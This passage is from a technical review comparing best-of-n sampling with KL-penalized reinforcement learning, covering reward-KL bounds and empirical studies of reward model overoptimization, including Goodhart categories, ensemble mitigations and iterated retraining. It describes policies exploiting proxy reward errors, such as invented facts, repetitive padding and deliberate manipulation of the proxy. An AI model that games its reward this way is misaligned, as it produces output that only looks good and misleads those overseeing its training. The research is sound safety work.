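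Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this asymmetry, together with the use of ranks alone, makes the log-quantile reward harder to exploit than the raw score. This is plausible when a response's score is far too high, because the response gains no more than it would for ranking first. However, the log-quantile reward does not protect against errors in the ranking itself, because a bad response that the reward model ranks first still gains as much as a good one would.

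### Reaching the target

Best-of-n samples its target exactly, whatever the reward, with no training that could stop short. KL-penalized RL has an exact target too, but the trained policy is only an approximation to it. By step 3 of the derivation, the policy's shortfall on the objective is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes KL-penalized RL as matching a target distribution, π\*. The best policy a network can represent is the one with the smallest KL divergence to π\*, because a policy's shortfall from the optimal objective equals that divergence times β, the weight on the KL penalty. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this identity to problems with many steps and random events between them. With β = 0.05, a policy that falls short by 0.1 is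 2 nats from π\*, so a nearly optimal objective is weak evidence that the policy resembles π\* when β is small.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that a given network may also be unable to represent the target distribution π\*. Dymetman argues that the best policy the network can represent can then be very different from π\*. In his example, three of five responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and for small β the target gives them probabilities of about 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy is close to these proportions but is correct only 93% of the time. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response a probability of 88%. Calculating J for both shows that the second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.06. If the network could represent only these two policies, successful training would then produce the second, which has lost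 most of its variety.

Sampling from π\* directly, without training, is impractical even though its formula is known. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The tilted probability of the next token depends on the rewards of all the complete responses that could follow it, and the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length.

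### Soft best-of-n as a bridge

Soft best-of-n approximates π\* without training. It picks one of its n draws with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where β now serves as a temperature. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) show in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* how n and β connect this method to the policies discussed so far. With n fixed, it approaches ordinary best-of-n as β falls toward zero and π_ref as β grows without limit. With β fixed, it approaches the RL optimum for that β as n increases.

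*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a bound on how fast this last limit arrives. Writing π_{n,β} for the soft best-of-n policy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{n,\beta}) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{C - 1}{n}\right), \qquad C = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

C is the average factor by which tilting raises the probability of the responses that π\* returns. Aminian and colleagues use the same quantity to measure coverage, which is how much probability π_ref already gives to the responses π\* would produce. A large C means poor coverage. In the five-response example with the original rewards, C is 2.3, so 100 draws bring soft best-of-n within about 0.013 nats of the RL optimum. If π\* almost always returns a response that π_ref gives once in a million tries, C is close to a million, and the bound is small only when n is much larger than C.

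The upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The paper also states a lower bound implying that the gap cannot generally shrink faster, but a small calculation conflicts with it. For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, and with β = 1, the exact gap is 0.0066 nats at n = 4 and 0.0015 nats at n = 8, so doubling n reduces it more than fourfold. The upper bound still holds, but it is loose in this case, allowing a gap of 0.026 nats at n = 8.

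A strong tilt needs many more draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper simplifies the bound to sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With β = 1 and 100 draws, the bound is less than 0.003 nats. With β = 0.1, it takes about 550,000 draws to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 nats. Separately, if π\* makes no response more than M + 1 times as likely as π_ref does, soft best-of-n loses at most a fraction M/(M + n) of π\*'s expected reward. With M = 49, the loss is at most 50% at n = 49 and under 5% at n = 1,000.

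Khalaf and colleagues object that soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, n and β, and propose a method with only one. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest reward. Averaged over this random number, a response at reward quantile u becomes (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)) times as likely as under the reference model, a factor close to an exponential function of u. When the rewards of reference responses are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the RL optimum with the same average reward. But because Best-of-Poisson uses only ranks, as best-of-n does, with any other reward distribution it approximates the optimum for the quantile u, which can be far from the optimum for the raw score.

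## Which method gains more reward per unit of KL in theory?

If training reaches its target exactly, no policy with the same KL divergence from π_ref has a higher average reward than the one KL-penalized RL produces, so best-of-n can at most tie. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) notes that this holds "by definition", because the RL target is the policy that maximizes average reward within a KL budget.

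The shortfall formula from the previous section, J(π\*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π\*), also gives the size of the gap. If π and π\* are equally far from π_ref, their KL penalties cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The two policies can therefore tie only if they are identical. Yang and colleagues use the same relation to show that a policy that stays within the KL budget and comes within ε of the best average reward is at most ε/β nats from π\*.

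Yang and colleagues also point out that, in practice, best-of-n often gets more reward at a given KL divergence than policies trained with RL. The optimal policy that RL aims for gets at least as much reward as best-of-n at the same KL divergence, so the trained policies must be falling short of that optimum.

### Normally distributed rewards

How much less reward best-of-n gains than perfectly solved RL at the same KL depends on the distribution of rewards among reference responses. Suppose this distribution is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As noted earlier, tilting then shifts it up by 1/β without changing its shape. The KL divergence between the original and shifted distributions is half the square of the shift, so tilting gains √(2·KL) standard deviations. Best-of-n gains the average of the highest of n draws from the original distribution.

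| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from tilting at the same KL | Best-of-n as a share of tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 92% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 95% |

Best-of-n gains slightly less reward per nat than the RL optimum because it also narrows the reward distribution. Best-of-8 uses 1.20 nats, while the RL optimum would need only 1.01 to reach the same average reward. The other 0.19 nats come from the change in the distribution's shape, as its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.61. Average reward doesn't reflect this narrowing, but a user might value it. At 1.20 nats, about 6% of the RL optimum's responses score below the reference average, compared with 0.4% for best-of-8, which returns such a response only when all eight draws are below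 average.

### A ceiling that depends on the tail

In several experiments, the proxy reward grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, as it does for tilting in the table. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of reward distributions, the reward can't grow faster than this under any policy.

The bound follows from the formula for the RL optimum. Measure rewards from the reference average, so that a policy's average reward is its gain. For any policy and any β, the gain minus β·KL is at most β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses. The reward is called sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log Z never exceeds its value for a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which is σ²/(2β²). In that case

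$$\text{gain} \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} \quad \text{for every } \beta > 0$$

The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2·KL), which gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The argument does not depend on how one obtains the policy, so the ceiling applies to both sampling and training. For best-of-n, Mroueh substitutes the standard KL formula into the ceiling and gets a tighter bound than the textbook one for the highest of n draws, σ√(2 log n). At n = 8 and σ = 1, the textbook bound is 2.04, Mroueh's is 1.55, and the actual gain for normal rewards is 1.42. Mroueh also claims in the introduction that optimized policies cannot reach the ceiling, but says in the conclusion only that the ceiling may not be tight. The second statement is correct, because when rewards are normal, tilting reaches the ceiling exactly.

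Every bounded reward is sub-Gaussian, but Mroueh notes that a typical reward model has no built-in bound because it ends in a linear layer. If the reward's upper tail is heavier, closer to that of an exponential distribution, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to KL. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm can't exceed the square-root ceiling, but a reference model with a heavier upper tail of rewards could raise it.

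A heavier upper tail also widens the gap between the methods. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, best-of-8 gains 1.72 and tilting gains 2.44 at the same KL divergence, so best-of-n gains 70% as much. At n = 1,000, the gains are 6.49 and 8.12, a ratio of 80%. The gap disappears when the long tail is on the lower side and has the exponential shape described in the previous section. The 91 to 95% in the table is therefore specific to normal rewards.

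The loss can be even larger when there are only a few possible responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* plots an example with three responses, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 raises the second response's probability from 20% to 54% because it outranks the most common response, although its reward is only slightly higher. The third response's probability rises from 5% to 23%, and the average reward is 0.28 at a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. At the same divergence, the RL optimum gives the third response a probability of 41%, lowers the second to 18%, and has an average reward of 0.37. In the paper's plot, best-of-n stays clearly below the reward-KL frontier until n is about 50, while soft best-of-n stays close to it if β is not too small.

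### Win rate instead of average reward

The ranking can reverse if one measures win rate. When responses don't repeat, a response at reward quantile u beats a fraction u of reference responses, so a policy's win rate is the average quantile of its responses. For best-of-n, the winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the win rate is

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The same result follows from symmetry. The n draws in best-of-n and the opponent's single draw are n + 1 independent responses from π_ref, each equally likely to have the highest reward. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

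Maximizing win rate is the RL problem with u as the reward, so its solution tilts π_ref by exp(u/β). Gui and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. In the notation used here, they find that

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1 - e^{-1/\beta}} - \beta, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{\text{win rate}}{\beta} - \log\left(\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\right)$$

They then compare best-of-n with this optimum. The difference is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. The last column of the table below shows the win rate of the RL optimum for the raw reward, assuming normal rewards.

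| n | Best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at the same KL | RL optimum for raw normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

At n = 8, best-of-n has a lower average reward than the RL optimum for raw rewards but a higher win rate. Both results fit the rule that RL has the best target for the reward it optimizes. Best-of-n is the exact optimum for log u, where u is the response's reward quantile, and log u is close to u − 1 when u is near 1. For large n, almost all the responses that best-of-n returns have quantiles near 1, so optimizing log u is nearly equivalent to optimizing u. The raw reward can be very different from both. By the same reasoning, RL with the quantile as its reward would have a slightly better target than best-of-n. Best-of-n comes close to that optimum because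 it uses ranks, and sampling itself gives no special advantage.

Whether win rate or average reward is the better measure depends on how far one trusts the gaps between rewards. Gui and colleagues argue for win rate when the data consists of pairwise preferences, because they hold that such data determines the reward only up to a strictly increasing transformation, which changes the average reward. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, however, the preference probabilities also determine the size of the gaps, so averages are meaningful. Gui and colleagues also say that win rate is unsuitable when rewards have an absolute scale, because it counts narrow and large wins equally. Their result motivated BoNBoN, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n.

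Beirami and colleagues show that n/(n + 1), like the KL formula, is only an upper bound when responses can repeat, in this case on the win rate. In the earlier example with one good and one bad response, each with probability 1/2, best-of-8 almost always returns the good one, but it ties whenever the opponent does too, which happens about half the time. With ties counting half, the win rate is 74.8%, far below the 88.9% from the formula. If ties counted as full wins, it would be 99.8%. Gui and colleagues count ties as wins, but they assume continuous rewards, for which ties never occur.

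### Dividing KL among prompts

The comparison so far has been for a single prompt. Developers usually report the average KL divergence over many prompts, and comparing the methods this way gives RL another advantage in average reward. Best-of-n with a fixed n has the same KL on every prompt, apart from the effect of repeats. As Mroueh's statement of the problem shows, the RL optimum under a limit on average KL uses the same β for every prompt, so its KL is higher on prompts where rewards vary more.

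When a prompt's rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, tilting gains σ²/β and uses σ²/(2β²) nats. For two prompts with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and β = 1, the gains are 1 and 9, for a total of 10, and the KL divergences are 0.5 and 4.5 nats, for a total of 5. With those 5 nats split equally, the best possible policy gains √5 on the first prompt and 3√5 on the second, or about 8.9 in total. At that split, a little more KL would gain 1.34 per nat on the second prompt but only 0.45 per nat on the first, so moving KL from the first to the second raises the total gain until both rates equal β.

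Best-of-32 uses almost exactly 2.5 nats per prompt and gains about 8.3 in total. This is 1.7 less than RL gains, with about 1.1 of the difference due to dividing the KL equally between the prompts and 0.7 due to the narrowing described above. A developer could recover part of the loss by using a different n for each prompt. Best-of-3 on the first prompt and best-of-261 on the second also use 5 nats in total and gain about 9.3, but they need 264 responses instead of 64.

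Dividing KL divergence equally among prompts maximizes win rate. Quantiles have the same uniform distribution on every prompt, so Gui and colleagues' optimal policy has the same KL divergence and win rate on each one. In the two-prompt example, RL on raw rewards wins 76.0% of comparisons on the first prompt and 98.3% on the second, an average of 87.2%. Best-of-32 wins 97.0% on both. A developer who wants most users to notice an improvement would prefer best-of-32 here, while one who cares about total reward and trusts the reward model's larger spread on the second prompt would prefer RL.

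### Very long responses

As the previous section mentioned, the two targets can become similar for very long responses, and they then agree even on average reward. Yang and colleagues first proved this for responses of m tokens, under two strong assumptions. The model is memoryless, meaning it draws each token from the same distribution regardless of earlier tokens. The reward is bounded and linear, meaning each token has a fixed score and the response's reward is the sum of these scores. They give RL a KL budget of mδ nats, set n = e^(mδ), and let m grow.

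1. Under these assumptions, the reward depends only on how often each token appears. By a standard result on rare events, the probability that a response has a particular set of token frequencies is roughly e^(−mD), where D is the KL divergence of those frequencies from the model's token distribution.
2. Among e^(mδ) draws, frequencies with D below δ almost certainly appear, and those with D above δ almost certainly don't. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring response among them.
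3. The RL optimum also has the highest reward available within δ nats per token, so both methods end up with the same token frequencies and the same reward per token.
4. Since the rewards per token agree, the relation between reward and distance given at the start of this section implies that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

In an example with three tokens, whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, Yang and colleagues found that the average token frequencies under best-of-n were already very close to the optimum when responses were 10 tokens long and n was about 3.

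The policies can differ even when they agree per token. The RL optimum for a memoryless model is also memoryless, but best-of-n is not. With the same three tokens, responses of two tokens and n = 2, the highest-scoring token appears in each position 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, it would fill both 11.2% of the time, but it does so only 7.8% of the time. One high-scoring token is often enough for a response to be selected, so selection favors a high score in the other position less strongly.

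The two policies also differ in how much the total reward varies. Under the RL optimum, its standard deviation grows with the square root of m, while under best-of-n, the highest reward among e^(mδ) draws stays within a roughly constant range. The divergence between the distributions over whole responses can therefore grow with m even as the divergence per token goes to zero. Yang and colleagues state in their abstract that the distributions must be close in KL divergence, which is true only per token.

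The paper also reports a numerical test that looks more favorable to best-of-n. For random distributions over more than 1,000 responses, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the RL optimum never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. Normally distributed rewards would give 0.20 nats at n = 8 and 0.67 nats at n = 1,000. The difference may come from the test's rewards, which are logarithms of random probabilities. Random probabilities are often generated by drawing uniform random numbers and dividing them by their sum. Their logarithms then have almost exactly the distribution for which best-of-n equals the RL optimum. If the test used this method, its result is weak evidence about learned reward models.

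Mroueh offers a bound for finite n. For rewards between −M and M and n = e^Δ, where Δ is the KL budget, the divergence of best-of-n from the RL optimum is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,M\left(e^{2M/\beta} - 1\right)}{\beta}\; e^{-\Delta/2}$$

The last factor shrinks as n grows, but β must also shrink for the RL optimum to use the larger KL budget. Tilting the reference policy by a reward in this range can't produce a KL divergence above 2M/β, so e^(2M/β) is at least e^Δ, which more than offsets the decrease in the last factor. The bound is at least 6.4 nats at n = 8 and at least 41 nats at n = 64, so it doesn't show that the policies converge.

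*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends Yang and colleagues' result to the case described in the previous section, where each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local scores. The token probabilities at the RL optimum then account for future rewards, so they depend on how much of the response remains. Far from the end of a long response, they converge to a fixed rule.

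Real language models have a limited context, so the first assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. However, there are so many possible contexts that actual responses may all be too short for the asymptotic result to apply. The assumption about rewards is harder to satisfy. The paper's examples of local rewards are repetition penalties and controlling text attributes. A reward model that scores a whole answer need not behave like a sum of local scores, since one wrong step can make a long solution worthless.

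## How does true quality rise and fall under each method?

The ceilings in the previous section apply to the proxy reward, but a developer cares about true quality. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far the two diverge under best-of-n and under RL. Their models date from the GPT-3 era, but researchers still use their experimental design and fitted curves.

### A reward model in place of people

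The gold reward came from the 6-billion-parameter reward model of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. In each pair of responses to a prompt, the one with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. The proxies were trained on 90,000 of these comparisons and tested on the other 10,000. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters barely beat chance, so the analysis leaves them out.

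The team then optimized each proxy with PPO, without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n. A single pool of responses is enough to measure best-of-n at every n up to the pool's size. Sort m responses by proxy score, and let g_i be the gold score of the response ranked i from the bottom. That response wins a random subset of size n if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so the average gold score of best-of-n is

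$$\sum_{i=n}^{m} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\, g_i$$

Scores averaged over many prompts form smooth curves, but scores on single prompts are erratic. In one example, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it chose the usual answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it chose a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't detect errors like this in the gold model, because it treats the gold model as the truth.

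### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward, with a and b fitted separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Both formulas contain a gain, a·d, which grows with the square root of KL, like the ceiling on the proxy reward in the previous section. They differ in the loss, which is b times the KL divergence for best-of-n and the slower-growing b·d·log d for RL.

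The formulas come from trial and error. The RL formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes that problem, but the resulting curve was much worse at predicting results outside the fitted range. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d requires an extra constant, and the best fits had exponents so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

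Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula had predicted the new results well. Although n grew by a factor of 60, KL rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 nats and d from 2.4 to 3.2. For RL, they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of their runs and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen all the data when they chose the formula.

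They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It eventually grew roughly in proportion to d under both methods, but their fits consistently underestimated it at high KL.

### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{with gold reward } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

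$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \text{with gold reward } b\,e^{a/b - 1}$$

As an example with invented numbers, let a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for RL.

| KL (nats) | n needed for this KL | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.39 |
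| 54.6 | 10²⁴ | −3.53 | 1.48 (peak) |

Best-of-n improves faster and peaks much earlier. The last two rows are hypothetical for best-of-n, since nobody can draw that many responses.

Under these formulas, the share of the peak gold reward lost by stopping at a given multiple of the ideal KL is the same for all values of a and b. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses 9% under best-of-n and 5% under RL. Stopping at twice the ideal KL loses 17% and 8%. At four times the ideal KL, best-of-n has lost its entire gain and RL has lost 39%. Stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late. Going far past the peak with best-of-n also takes many more samples: in the example, doubling the KL from 6.25 nats requires raising n from about 1,400 to about 730,000.

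### Larger reward models and more data

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b fell under both methods. For RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, so the improvement comes entirely from the fall in b. Small changes in b have a large effect under RL because the peak depends on b exponentially. In the invented example, lowering RL's b from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 to 403 nats and raises its height from 1.48 to 3.01.

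Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over them gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

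Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand the same amount of optimization, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues later found a counterexample when they trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and applied best-of-n to each. Best-of-n did not overoptimize the model with the highest validation loss, but it did overoptimize some with lower losses.

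A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was also almost the same, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Best-of-n and RL on the same proxy

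RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. An RL policy may still be improving at a KL where the gold reward for best-of-n has already peaked. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward makes the two methods look much more alike. At first, RL needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later overtakes best-of-n and peaks at a higher gold reward. A developer can find that peak only by measuring true quality during training, because the proxy reward keeps rising past it. The comparison used one PPO setup with mostly default settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might produce different trends.

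### The effect of a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested different KL penalties using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. As the theory suggests, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but it didn't measurably change the gold reward, so it had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early.

The KL penalty raised only the proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards, and the team turned it off in all their other RL runs. They caution that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, but it seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the team doesn't know why.

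### Noise and extrapolation

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of several ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. A response with a high proxy score is then likely to have both high quality and lucky noise. If X and Z are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score c is

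$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The formula is also approximately right if X is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range, whatever its distribution. Suppose X and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the fraction is 1/2. Best-of-64 then raises the average proxy reward by 3.31 and the average gold reward by 1.65. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. Half of the apparent gain is noise at every n, but the gold reward never falls. This kind of noise can therefore explain why true quality improves more slowly than the proxy, but not why it declines after the peak. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and the coefficient a as the size of this effect.

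"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Under this explanation, b measures how badly the proxy extrapolates, and larger reward models have a smaller b because they extrapolate better. The explanation fits the curves, but the experiment doesn't separate extrapolation errors from other causes.

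The taxonomy's other two categories are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, this would look like regressional Goodhart. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

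### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

If extrapolation causes the decline, it should help to gather fresh comparisons on the optimized policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues derive a prediction from the RL formula. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

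$$d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Using k rounds instead of one adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. At the RL peak in the invented example, a second round would add 1.02, a third 0.60 and a fourth 0.43. Retraining does not affect losses already included in the coefficient a, such as those from noise.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, though a small amount remained after the fourth. For most variants, the gains leveled off after three rounds. It worked much better to train each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far than to use the alternatives.

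The log k term predicts diminishing gains, but the experiment doesn't test the formula closely. One of the more robust variants restarted from the original policy in every round, so its distances didn't accumulate, and the growing dataset probably changed the coefficients.

### Combining several reward models

Different reward models may make different mistakes, so a response that exploits one of them may score poorly with the others. Coste and colleagues tested this idea under both best-of-n and PPO. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model 7 billion, and their proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. The team combined their scores in three ways:

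- the average of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, which penalizes disagreement.

With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average for single proxies. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the improvement was about 75%. Best-of-n with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but the plain average still overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

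The ensembles were less effective against overoptimization under PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a β of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which significantly lowered the final gold reward. A strong KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

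Penalizing disagreement among the five proxies also mattered more under PPO than under best-of-n. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, best-of-n won 73.8% of comparisons against its single-proxy version when it used the disagreement penalty, and 72.3% when it used the plain average. Under PPO, the corresponding win rates were 63.1% and 56.2%. An average can still be high when one proxy greatly overrates a response, and PPO seems to find such responses. In runs with noisy labels and smaller proxies, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the average, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty.

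With a single proxy reward model, best-of-n sometimes returned short answers with invented facts, while PPO produced long, repetitive ones, such as an answer that repeatedly called Seattle's airport a major hub.

Coste and colleagues also qualitatively reproduced Gao and colleagues' trends with reward model size and data. Overoptimization under best-of-n was hard to see within their range of n, so they used noisy labels to make it visible. Their plots don't establish which method gains more per nat, because they calculated KL for PPO as half the average squared log ratio, which is a good approximation only for small changes. If they applied this formula to whole responses, a reported KL of 150 would correspond to a typical log ratio of only about 17.

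*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall of gold reward under PPO, using a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Training against an ensemble made from a single reward model with three output layers gave about the same gold reward as training against three separate models.

### Do the curves hold on newer models?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the general pattern of a rise followed by a decline, but they don't test the two formulas side by side on current models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) came closest to a replication in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n up to n = 8,192 to responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3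 model. Instead of training a policy with RL, they reweighted the same responses by exponential tilting.

Their aim was to find how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons M, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly. For normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

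where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The KL part is the square-root ceiling from the previous section. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data reveals nothing about the rest. The policy therefore can't gain more than it would by picking the best of those 2pM responses. With p = 1, the data limit is equivalent to 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

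The measured peaks rose roughly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve proportional to √log M plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80.3% for one in √M. The difference between the first two was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies. The results were similar under tilting, which suggests that the data limit does not depend on the method. However, Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts.

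Under the theory, gold reward plateaus rather than declines. In the proof, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Expected proxy and gold rewards are therefore equal for every policy, so raising one can't lower the other. Gold reward can decline only if the proxy is wrong on average about the responses it favors, as in extremal Goodhart.

*APLOT* (2025) tests its own reward model under best-of-n, with policies of 3 and 7 billion parameters and a gold model of 27 billion. The gold reward rose steadily up to a KL of 5 nats (n of about 400), but that range is too short to rule out a later peak. *RePO* (2025) applies Gao and colleagues' formula to direct training on preference pairs and finds a good fit. It replaces d with the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, and the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4. The fit therefore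 shows that a similar curve appears in this setting, but it doesn't test the original relation between gold reward and KL.

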